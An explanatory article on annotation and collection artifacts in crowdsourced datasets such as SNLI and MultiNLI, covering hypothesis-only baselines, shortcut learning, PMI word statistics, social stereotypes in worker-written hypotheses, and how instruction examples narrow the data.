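# Annotation and collection artifacts in crowdsourced training data

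## How crowdsourced datasets are made and what an artifact is

Annotation artifacts and collection artifacts are accidental patterns in a dataset that let a machine-learning model predict the right answer without doing the task the dataset is meant to teach or test. They are common in datasets that paid online workers have written or labelled. A model trained on such data can learn the pattern instead of the task. It then scores well on the test too, because the test questions usually come from the same workers and procedure. Much of the research concerns English datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding how the meanings of two sentences relate.

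### Why researchers pay for labels

The models discussed here are trained by supervised learning. A developer assembles examples, each of which pairs an input with the answer the model should give, called the label. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. A feature is any property of the input that the model can use to predict the label, such as the presence of a word, the length of a sentence, or a patch of green in a photograph. Nobody specifies which features the model should use, so it can use any that help it match inputs to labels.

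Someone has to supply the labels, and trained annotators are slow and expensive. In late 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" post small tasks at a fixed price and workers choose which to do. People who do this kind of work, usually online and paid per task, are called crowdworkers. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers were at one time signed up and that the work is typically underpaid.

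Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) made an early case for using crowdworkers in language research in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They took five tasks that already had expert labels and bought 21,690 new labels on Mechanical Turk for just under $26. For one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, 8,000 labels cost $8, and the majority vote of ten workers matched the expert label 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other 91% and 96% of the time on different parts of the same data. But all five tasks only asked workers to pick an option or enter a number. Later projects also asked workers to write the sentences, and good agreement on existing sentences is no evidence about what workers will write themselves.

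Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, as Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm. AI companies now recruit professionals by the hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, in which several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes the answer ideal. These workers are paid far better and spend hours on each task, but they still write text to someone else's specification.

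### The SNLI and MultiNLI protocol

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. If the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, the label is entailment. For example, "Crude Oil Prices Slump" entails "Oil prices drop". If the hypothesis cannot be true when the premise is, the label is contradiction. If it could be true or false, the label is neutral. Researchers liked the task because it seemed to require understanding what sentences mean and little else.

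Before 2015, the hand-labelled datasets for natural language inference were small. Most had fewer than a thousand examples, too few to train a neural network. Their labels were also ambiguous. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which was meant to solve both problems. It has 570,152 sentence pairs, and the two sentences in each pair describe the same scene.

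The premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that other crowdworkers had written for some 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers took part through Mechanical Turk. A worker saw one caption without its photograph and wrote three more: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions gave an example of each. Workers could also report problems and read a page of frequently asked questions, which grew as the work went on.

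*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces one complete set from SNLI, with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| The worker's instruction | Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Write something definitely true | Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| Write something that might be true | Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
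| Write something definitely false | Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

The label is thus fixed before the sentence exists. For a contradiction, the worker gets the word "false" and has to write a sentence to suit it, rather than judging an existing pair. The sentences workers wrote, called hypotheses, average 8.3 words and punctuation marks, compared with 14.1 for the premises. Bowman and colleagues observed that hypotheses tended to be as short as they could be while still allowing a clear judgment.

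About a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, then went through a checking round. Four more workers labelled each of these pairs without knowing the writer's intended label, and the label that at least three of the five people chose became the official one. The official label matched the writer's for 91.2% of the pairs, and about 2% had no majority. Some early checkers turned out to be guessing at random, so the researchers deleted their answers and restricted the job to about 30 workers they trusted.

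Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure for a successor, MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs. They considered SNLI too narrow because captions describe visible scenes, so sentences about time, belief or obligation hardly occur. MultiNLI takes its premises from ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The 387 workers were recruited through a different platform, Hybrid, and the instructions came in five versions to suit the material. As with SNLI, a worker read a line and wrote one sentence that is definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that is definitely incorrect. For the checking round, the researchers labelled 1% of the pairs themselves and paid workers a $1 bonus for each answer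 that matched theirs. Agreement was about as high as for SNLI.

The design has safeguards, but they do not rule out artifacts. Filling all three boxes for every premise gives the dataset equal numbers of each label, so a model gains nothing by always guessing the same label. However, nothing in the procedure makes a given word or sentence length equally common under all three labels. The checking round only establishes whether the label is right for each pair. The sentence about the woman not taking money for her sticks passes, and would still pass if half of all contradictions in the corpus contained the word "not". Artifacts are a problem with how such features are distributed across the dataset and, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, do not make any single example incorrect.

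"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" introduced the term "annotation artifacts" for patterns that arise when a task's framing influences workers' choices. It showed the size of the problem with a simple text classifier that labelled 67% of SNLI's test set correctly without access to the premises.

### Shortcuts, and what a random split can measure

A pattern in the data does harm when a model relies on it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy problem, training a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they put the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing,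 because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would have had shape in mind, but nothing in the data favours it. Position here is a shortcut, a feature that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the task at large. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a stricter, formal definition, in which a rival rule r is a shortcut for the true rule f if r(x) = f(x) for every x in the training set and r has a shorter description than f. Artifacts in real datasets match the labels less exactly. A word like "nobody" goes with contradiction most of the time, not always, so a rule built on it accounts for only part of the training data, and a model can still reduce its training error by learning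 more.

Whether a test exposes a shortcut depends on where the test examples come from. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) defines a test as in-distribution when inputs X and labels Y have the same joint probability as in training, P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), and as out-of-distribution when the two differ. In practice, an in-distribution test is one whose examples researchers collected in the same way as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test is useful for exposing shortcuts when it breaks the accidental patterns of the training data, for example by showing stars in corners where they never appeared in training, or cows on a beach to a network trained only on cows on grass.

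The usual way to get a test set is to shuffle the whole dataset and set some of it aside, which makes the test in-distribution almost by definition. Suppose that 1,000 hypotheses in a corpus contain "nobody" and that 900 of these are contradictions. If a random tenth of the corpus becomes the test set, it will contain about 100 of these hypotheses, about 90 of them contradictions. The rule "nobody means contradiction" is therefore right about 90% of the time in both the training and test sets. A model that has learned only this rule shows no drop in accuracy on these hypotheses between training and test, and a larger test set would only measure the same accuracy more precisely.

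SNLI and MultiNLI both keep each premise within a single split of the data, so a model cannot benefit from having memorised a premise. But the splits still share the same instructions and pool of writers, which is why *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) proposes having different people write the training and test sets. MultiNLI also takes half of its test set, the "mismatched" half, from five kinds of text that are absent from the training data. This half is out-of-distribution in subject and style, but new texts do not remove an artifact if the hypotheses are still written in the same way. MultiNLI's hypotheses all come from the same instructions, and the classifier that sees only hypotheses did nearly as well on the mismatched half (52.3%) as on the matched half (53.9%).

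There is direct evidence that random splits generally overstate how well models perform. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared scores on random splits with scores on fresh samples from similar sources, such as another newspaper or the next day's tweets. Scores were higher on the random split in all seven tasks. In one task, a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It made about 80% fewer errors than guessing would on the random split, but only 45% fewer on fresh samples. These are old models, and a model that does worse on new data has not necessarily been using an artifact. Søgaard and colleagues note that annotators' habits could explain the gap in only one of the seven tasks, and they found that changes in language over time also matter. Artifacts and over-optimistic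 random splits both remain concerns. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from four decades and count both among 22 recurring problems.

### Annotation artifacts and collection artifacts

The word "artifact" covers patterns with different origins. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes annotation artifacts from collection artifacts. Annotation artifacts are patterns that crowdworkers produce when they write part of each example, such as the hypotheses in SNLI. Collection artifacts are imbalances between features and labels that come from how the examples were gathered.

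Du and colleagues give no example of a collection artifact, but Geirhos and colleagues describe a case that fits. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because the data pooled hospitals with different rates of disease, not because anyone had written anything misleading. Collection artifacts can arise without crowdworkers, so Du and colleagues are too narrow in tracing both sorts of artifact to crowdsourcing.

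The distinction is useful mainly for deciding what to change. Different instructions or writers might reduce an annotation artifact, whereas a collection artifact requires a different choice of examples. The two look the same in the finished dataset, so counting how often each word occurs under each label will show that "sleeping" goes with contradiction, but not which kind of artifact this is.

Annotation and collection can both contribute to the same artifact. In the SNLI FAQ, Bowman and colleagues warned workers against reusing the same sentence for many different prompts, which they had seen in a few cases. A worker who thinks of a sentence that is false of nearly any photograph can paste it under one caption after another. The sentence is an annotation artifact because the worker chose its wording. Collection also matters, because how strongly those words are tied to the label depends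 on how many copies the researchers let into the corpus.

Du and colleagues claim that artifacts of both sorts cause a skew in the training data, in which a few frequent features (the head of the distribution) carry much of the information about the label. They also claim that neural networks trained on such data come to rely on the head and neglect the many rarer features in the tail. Their experiments mostly address this second claim, using two BERT-type models trained on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against evidence. They give less evidence that artifacts cause the skew. They expect it to be weaker in datasets whose inputs crowdworkers did not write, but they did not measure it in any such dataset.

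## How writing a hypothesis to order gives away its label

SNLI workers wrote three sentences for each caption, with a different writing task for each label. Gururangan and colleagues identified the words that were unusually common under each label and inferred from them how workers had approached each task. Workers used different methods for different labels, so a reader who knows the methods can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

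### What workers write for each label

The safe way to write an entailment is to say less than the premise does, because removing information from a true sentence is very unlikely to make it false. Workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". They changed exact numbers to "some", "various" or "at least", and wrote "person" or "human" where the premise mentioned a man or a woman. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of "A dog runs in a field" becoming "An animal is outside".

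A neutral hypothesis needs something that the premise leaves open. Workers often added a purpose or a cause, as in the sentence about the woman who sells bamboo sticks to provide for her family, and the word "because" is much more common under this label in MultiNLI. A caption may describe a man doing tricks on a dirt bike, but it rarely gives his reason, so a worker can supply one without contradicting the caption. Workers also added modifiers ("tall", "sad", "popular") and superlatives ("first", "favorite", "most"). Phrases about intentions, such as "waiting for" and "practicing for", also point to neutral.

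Workers wrote contradictions in two main ways. One was to negate the premise with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In an example from a poster by Gururangan and colleagues, the premise describes an older man in a red cap painting the Golden Gate Bridge, and the worker wrote "Nobody wears a cap." The other was to name something incompatible with the scene. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "naked" contradicts any description of clothing. "Cat" is also common, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

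Some of these contradictions only work because both sentences describe the same photograph. A street with a cyclist in it could also contain a cat, but Román Jaimes points out that people who judge caption data tend to treat the caption as a complete description and assume that anything important it leaves out is absent. This makes contradictions easy to write, because nearly any unrelated scene will do. In SNLI's training data, he counted "nobody is" 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. "Is sleeping" occurred 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions, and "watching tv" 1,119 times, 94% in contradictions.

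### Why workers would settle on these methods

A worker who earns a fixed amount per item earns more per hour by writing faster. Someone who has noticed that "the man is sleeping" is false of nearly every caption can write the next contradiction in a few seconds, without reading the premise closely. A subtler contradiction takes longer to think of, pays the same, and is more likely to make other people disagree about the label. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted their methods to write quickly, though the worked example in the instructions may also have suggested some of these methods. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, add that the procedure neither guides workers towards less obvious sentences nor rewards them for writing any.

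This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the finished text. Neither group interviewed workers or compared different rates of pay. A later experiment suggests that pay cannot be the only cause. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to three language models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are not paid. The models' hypotheses were much like the workers'. Their entailments were full of words like "activity" and "outdoors", and their neutral hypotheses added feelings, intentions and friendships. In the training set GPT-4 generated, the word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times. Contradictions account for 92% of these uses, and roughly a third of all the contradictions GPT-4 wrote contain the word.

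The models had learned from human writing, possibly including SNLI itself, so their hypotheses are not independent evidence. Still, they did not simply copy SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak compared the words of each model's hypotheses with those of the SNLI hypotheses for the same premise and label, and found an average overlap of only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words). The most likely explanation is that asking any writer for a sentence with a given label favours a few easy solutions, and that payment per item gives people a further reason to use them.

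### Measuring how strongly a word goes with a label

Counting the commonest words under each label would mostly turn up "a", "the" and "is". Gururangan and colleagues therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Here p(word, label) is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and p(word) and p(label) are the probabilities that each occurs at all. If the two are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive PMI means they occur together more often than by chance. Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(word) gives a form that is easier to work with, log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ], where p(label | word) is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label.

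Proebsting and Poliak report that "sleeping" occurred 1,747 times in a part of SNLI, with 84% of those occurrences in contradictions. Since about a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, its PMI with that label is log(0.84 / 0.333), or 0.92 using natural logarithms. "Cats" occurred only 199 times, 89% of them in contradictions, and has a slightly higher PMI of 0.98. Any word that occurs only in contradictions reaches the maximum PMI of about 1.10, even if it occurs only three times in the corpus, so a misspelling could top the list by accident.

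To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts before computing anything, a step called add-100 smoothing. In effect, each word starts with 100 imaginary occurrences under each of the three labels. This barely changes the figures for common words but pulls those for rare words towards zero:

| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
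| sleeping | 1,747 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| cats | 199 | 89% | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| a word used three times | 3 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.02 |

After smoothing, "sleeping" ranks well above "cats", and the accidental word scores close to zero. The top words in the lists are strongly tied to a label and reasonably common.

By the same counts, though, even a "reasonably common" word like "sleeping" occurs in only about 3% of contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues take the low frequency of even their strongest words to mean that workers used many different methods. Consistent with this, Proebsting and Poliak found that a simple word-counting classifier trained on SNLI with only the ten most informative words did little better than always giving the same answer. With ten words, the same kind of classifier got more than 60% right on each of the datasets that language models had written. SNLI's artifacts are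 thus more varied than the machine-written ones, and a classifier needs many words to benefit from them.

### Sentence length

If workers write entailments by leaving out information and neutral hypotheses by adding it, neutral hypotheses should be longer. Gururangan and colleagues found that they are in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with at most 5 are entailments. Both shares would be about a third if length were unrelated to the label.

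They also found that 8.8% of entailments use only words from the premise, in any order, compared with only 0.2% of neutral hypotheses and contradictions. This suggests that some workers wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis cannot detect this overlap, but the overlap helps explain why short hypotheses tend to be entailments. MultiNLI shows similar trends, although length predicts the label less well there, possibly because its premises come from such different kinds of text.

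### Predicting the label without the premise

Word lists and lengths show that individual features of the hypothesis are related to the label. To measure how well such features predict the label together, researchers train a hypothesis-only classifier. They delete the premise from every example, train a new model to predict the label from the hypothesis, and evaluate it on the test set. Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, the model should learn little from one alone. The natural comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always answering with the most common label.

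Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a standard program for sorting texts into categories. It treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it captures almost no grammar. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the same guessing strategy. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

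Some of the classifier's correct answers are due to chance, so its 67.0% accuracy on SNLI doesn't mean that two thirds of the examples have a give-away in the hypothesis. Suppose that the classifier identifies the label from the hypothesis in some share of the examples and predicts the most common label in the rest. An accuracy of 67.0% then means that it identifies the label in about half of SNLI, and 53.9% means a little over a quarter of MultiNLI. These are still large shares for a task that is meant to be impossible without the premise.

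Stronger classifiers have raised these scores somewhat. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) got 70.1% on SNLI hypotheses with BERT. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) got 61.7% on MultiNLI with a version of T5, another pretrained language model. BERT can extract much more from a sentence than fastText can, yet the gain on SNLI is small, so most of the usable information there seems to lie in single words and short phrases. A low score can also reflect a weak classifier, so any such score is a lower limit on how much the hypotheses give away about the label. In 2025, Román Jaimes got only 61.6% on SNLI with the small network ELECTRA-Small, less than fastText had scored on the same corpus seven years earlier.

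Hypotheses written by language models give away their labels more often than those written by people. Proebsting and Poliak had language models write three datasets, and BERT classifiers given only the hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of the examples correctly, compared with 72% on SNLI. The classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's.

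### Hypotheses that nobody wrote to order

If hypotheses give away their labels because people wrote them to order, datasets made in other ways should show less of this problem. Poliak and colleagues tested this on ten datasets with a neural network they had modified to read only the hypothesis. They call SNLI and MultiNLI "elicited", because people wrote the hypotheses for a given label. In five "judged" datasets, people only labeled sentence pairs that came from automatic methods or existing text. The other three are "recast", meaning that a program converted them from datasets for other tasks with little human involvement.

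| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Number of examples | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% | +34.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched | Elicited | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% | +20.1 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | Elicited | (same corpus) | 55.2% | 35.2% | +20.0 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% | +6.5 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% | +5.4 |
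| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% | +21.1 |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% | +3.6 |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

(The MultiNLI figures are for its development sets, which Poliak and colleagues used because the test labels were not public.)

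The elicited datasets do come out worst, apart from SPR. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the four datasets with no improvement are also the four smallest. The network always gave the most common label on these, and it may have had too few examples to learn anything else. SICK is one of these four, yet Lai and Hockenmaier found, in earlier work cited by Gururangan and colleagues, that simple features of the dataset, including the presence of negation, predict its labels very well.

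Comparing word statistics in SNLI and MPE is more convincing because it does not require training a network. Both datasets draw on Flickr30k captions, but the MPE hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions, whose writers were describing a photograph and had no label in mind. Individual words gave away the contradiction label far less in MPE. Poliak and colleagues listed the ten words most strongly associated with contradiction in each dataset. Each SNLI word appeared in a contradiction at least 81% of the time. Three of these words refer to sleeping and four express some form of absence ("Nobody", "alone", "no", "empty"). The strongest MPE word, "boy", appeared in a contradiction only 67% of the time.

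In the two larger recast datasets, a hypothesis can reveal its label for other reasons. In FN+, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often produced broken English, such as "That is the way the system creations". In a sample that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. The network could therefore beat the baseline by detecting bad grammar.

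Hypotheses in SPR state, for instance, that someone or something in the premise was sentient. The network correctly accepted this claim about "Experts" and rejected it about "The campaign", and anyone could do the same without reading the premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a separate kind of bias, because the network is exploiting a regularity of the real world. Those examples are still poor tests of inference, although the regularity a model learns from them is true.

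### Stereotypes in the hypotheses

When a caption does not settle what to write, workers also fall back on assumptions about people. *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (Rudinger, May and Van Durme, 2017) used PMI to find which words in SNLI's hypotheses are associated with words for groups of people in the premises. "Gossip", "husbands" and "bikinis" appeared unusually often in hypotheses for premises about women, as did "supervisors", "engineers" and "workers" for premises about men. Individual examples could be much worse. One worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" for a premise about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca. A premise about an African American man looking at meat outside a building got the hypothesis "A black man is in jail".

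The gender stereotypes appeared under all three labels but looked strongest under neutral. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking for something that "might be true" encourages stereotypes, because the worker has to invent a plausible detail and little in the caption restricts the choice. When a premise gave someone's race or nationality, workers often wrote a contradiction by simply swapping it for another.

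PMI finds the strongest associations, which may be rare. Rudinger and colleagues counted any pair of words that occurred together at least five times and did not smooth the counts, so misspellings such as "wemon" also rank near the top of their lists. Some associations may also come from the photographs, for example if the captions describe more men than women at building sites. The photographs do not explain the offensive sentences, because the workers never saw the images and nothing in the captions supports what they wrote. Associations with race were weaker than those with gender, but the researchers warn that this may only reflect the smaller number of examples.

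Proebsting and Poliak found similar gender stereotypes in hypotheses that language models wrote. GPT-4's hypotheses associated "woman" with ovens and baking, and "man" with suits and mowing. Among the exceptions, Llama and Mistral both associated premises about a woman with the word "scientist" in entailments.

### What a hypothesis-only score can establish

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, but not that a model given both sentences predicts it that way. The hypothesis-only classifier had nothing else to learn from, while a model given both sentences might use the give-away words, the relation between the sentences, or both. To find out, researchers have to test that model itself. Gururangan and colleagues began to do this by scoring existing models separately on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those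 it got wrong.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise by editing it. They chose 300 SNLI examples that were likely to contain artifacts and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. In one original premise, a girl walked an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis that she was riding it in a desert was a contradiction. The new premise put her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which made the hypothesis an entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old answer and be wrong every time. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT that they had trained on SNLI, labeled about 73% of the edited examples correctly, so it had clearly learned to use the premise.

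The title of their paper is too strong, though. The same model scored 91% on the ordinary test set, 18 points higher than on the edited examples. When the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment, the model was right only 42% of the time. Some of the drop may have other causes, since hand-edited premises can be unusual. But Srikanth and Rudinger attribute some of the remaining errors to artifacts that overrode the premise. They call hypothesis-only scores "agnostic warning signs", which is a fair description of such scores on their own.

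Elazar and colleagues got a less reassuring result for MultiNLI. They took examples that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from a random other example. The two sentences were then unrelated, so the model should have changed its answer. Twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of cases. Models that received only the question also scored highly on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, but models trained on the full input changed their answers at least 97% of the time when the paired text changed.

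The same study contains a hint that the MultiNLI examples themselves cause the problem. GPT-3, a language model not specially trained for the experiment, changed its answer 93% of the time when given only instructions. When the researchers put one MultiNLI example of each label in the prompt, the figure fell to 66%. Elazar and colleagues caution that GPT-3's training data may have included the dataset, in which case the examples could have triggered memorised answers. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

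With newer models, a high score from a partial input can reflect skilful guessing as well as a flaw in the data. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models the answer options of multiple-choice tests without the questions. All of them did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a test of school science. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Sometimes a model picked an option for a superficial reason, such as one number looking "messier" than the others, but often it tried to work out the missing question. On the science test, these guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly. However, the models may have met some of the questions in training, and written reasoning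 is not always a reliable guide to how a model reached its answer.

A low hypothesis-only score does not prove that a dataset is clean. Feng and colleagues showed this with a deliberately absurd version of SNLI. They made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot beat chance on this dataset, because each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, but a model that also receives the premise can get the label directly from it. They also found a milder case in the real SNLI. Giving their hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. For example, the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" is a contradiction if that noun is "camera", presumably because children in such captions are usually smiling at the camera.

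Dataset builders still use the hypothesis-only test as evidence that their data is free of artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, on which two versions of Google's Gemma model scored only 21% to 29% without the premises, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the models were first trained on SEA-NLI's own hypotheses. Without that training, a model can't learn which words go with which label in the dataset, and would probably score badly even if the artifacts were there.

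## How instructions and a few prolific writers narrow the data

About 2,500 workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, and all of them read the same instructions, which Bowman and colleagues reproduce in full. The instructions included an example caption, "Two dogs are running through a field," with one suitable sentence for each label. "There are animals outdoors" was definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" was definitely false.

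Much of the example in the instructions recurs in the corpus. Gururangan and colleagues found "outdoors" and "animal" among the five words most strongly associated with entailment. Workers wrote many of the neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose that the caption does not mention, as the example does with "to catch a stick". In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak examined, "couch" occurs 477 times, 81% of them in contradictions. Because the instructions illustrate each label with a different sentence, whatever workers borrow from a sentence becomes associated with its label.

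Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers by bringing similar sentences to mind. The corpus alone cannot confirm this, because every worker saw the same example and there is no comparison group. "Outdoors" is also a useful word for describing many photographs, with or without the example.

Proebsting and Poliak (2024) point out in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* that language models given SNLI's instructions also borrow from the example. Mistral used "There" 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments, and "sitting" 14,564 times, 83% of them in contradictions. "There" does not give away the label in the human-written hypotheses, so the models may follow the example's wording more literally than people do. Language models are known to copy from their prompts, but this experiment also had no version without the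 example for comparison.

### From the instructions to the data

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same effect in 14 English datasets, most of which consist of questions and answers. The instructions for each contained 8.4 examples on average. The researchers read these examples, noted recurring sequences of two or more words, merged near-equivalents, and chose the most frequent as the dominant pattern. They then searched the finished dataset for it. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's instruction examples shared its dominant pattern, and so did about 60% of the items that workers wrote.

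| Dataset | Dominant pattern | Instruction examples | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 57% | 60% |
| DROP | "How many" field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns | 70% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| MC-TACO (duration questions) | "How long" | 100% | – | 87.6% |
| HybridQA | "Which is", "Which was" etc. | 29.4% | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Quoref is meant to test whether a model can work out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing, but more than half of its questions ask for someone's name, which is a much narrower task. DROP is meant to test reasoning with numbers, but nearly two thirds of its questions ask for a number of years or a count of field goals, yards, points or touchdowns. The instructions cannot be the only cause in DROP, because writers could ask about touchdowns only if the passage was about American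 football.

In Quoref and four other datasets, the pattern was more common in the collected data than in the instructions. Workers on four of these five datasets had received ten or more examples, so adding examples does not solve the problem if they resemble each other.

The averages probably overstate the effect of the instructions. In four of the datasets, the dominant pattern is "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which would be common in almost any set of English questions. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. This argument is reasonable for specific phrases like "What is the name" but weaker for "What is".

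The same group got better evidence from a small experiment in which ten graduate students in language processing wrote questions for the Quoref and MC-TACO tasks, working from instructions with and without examples. "What is the name" made up 32% of the Quoref questions with examples and 8% without. For MC-TACO, "How long" made up 68% with examples and 38% without. The questions also followed fewer patterns with examples, five instead of nine for Quoref and four instead of ten for MC-TACO. "How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so it was common even without examples. Each percentage comes from at most 50 questions, and graduate students may not behave like crowdworkers.

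Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, got a similar result with crowdworkers. They asked workers to imagine that somebody wanted to know which films they "like", "love" or "prefer", and to answer with a particular film in mind. In the 40 answers collected for each verb, workers tended to repeat the verb from the question.

In CCPE-M, a set of conversations in which one person played a digital assistant and asked a user about films, the wording of the assistants' guidelines influenced users who had never read them. More than half of the sentences in the guidelines contained a form of "like". The assistants used the word in 72% of their opening turns, and when they did, 58% of the users repeated it in their first reply.

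The other dataset Hansen and Søgaard studied, Taskmaster-1, is unusual because its creators used two versions of the guidelines to reduce this kind of bias. In its cinema-booking conversations, the film came up before the city 75% of the time when the guidelines listed the film first, and 57% of the time when they did not. But people mentioned the city before the cinema at least 90% of the time under both versions. The order of the instructions seems to matter most where the task does not suggest an order.

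### Training on narrowed data

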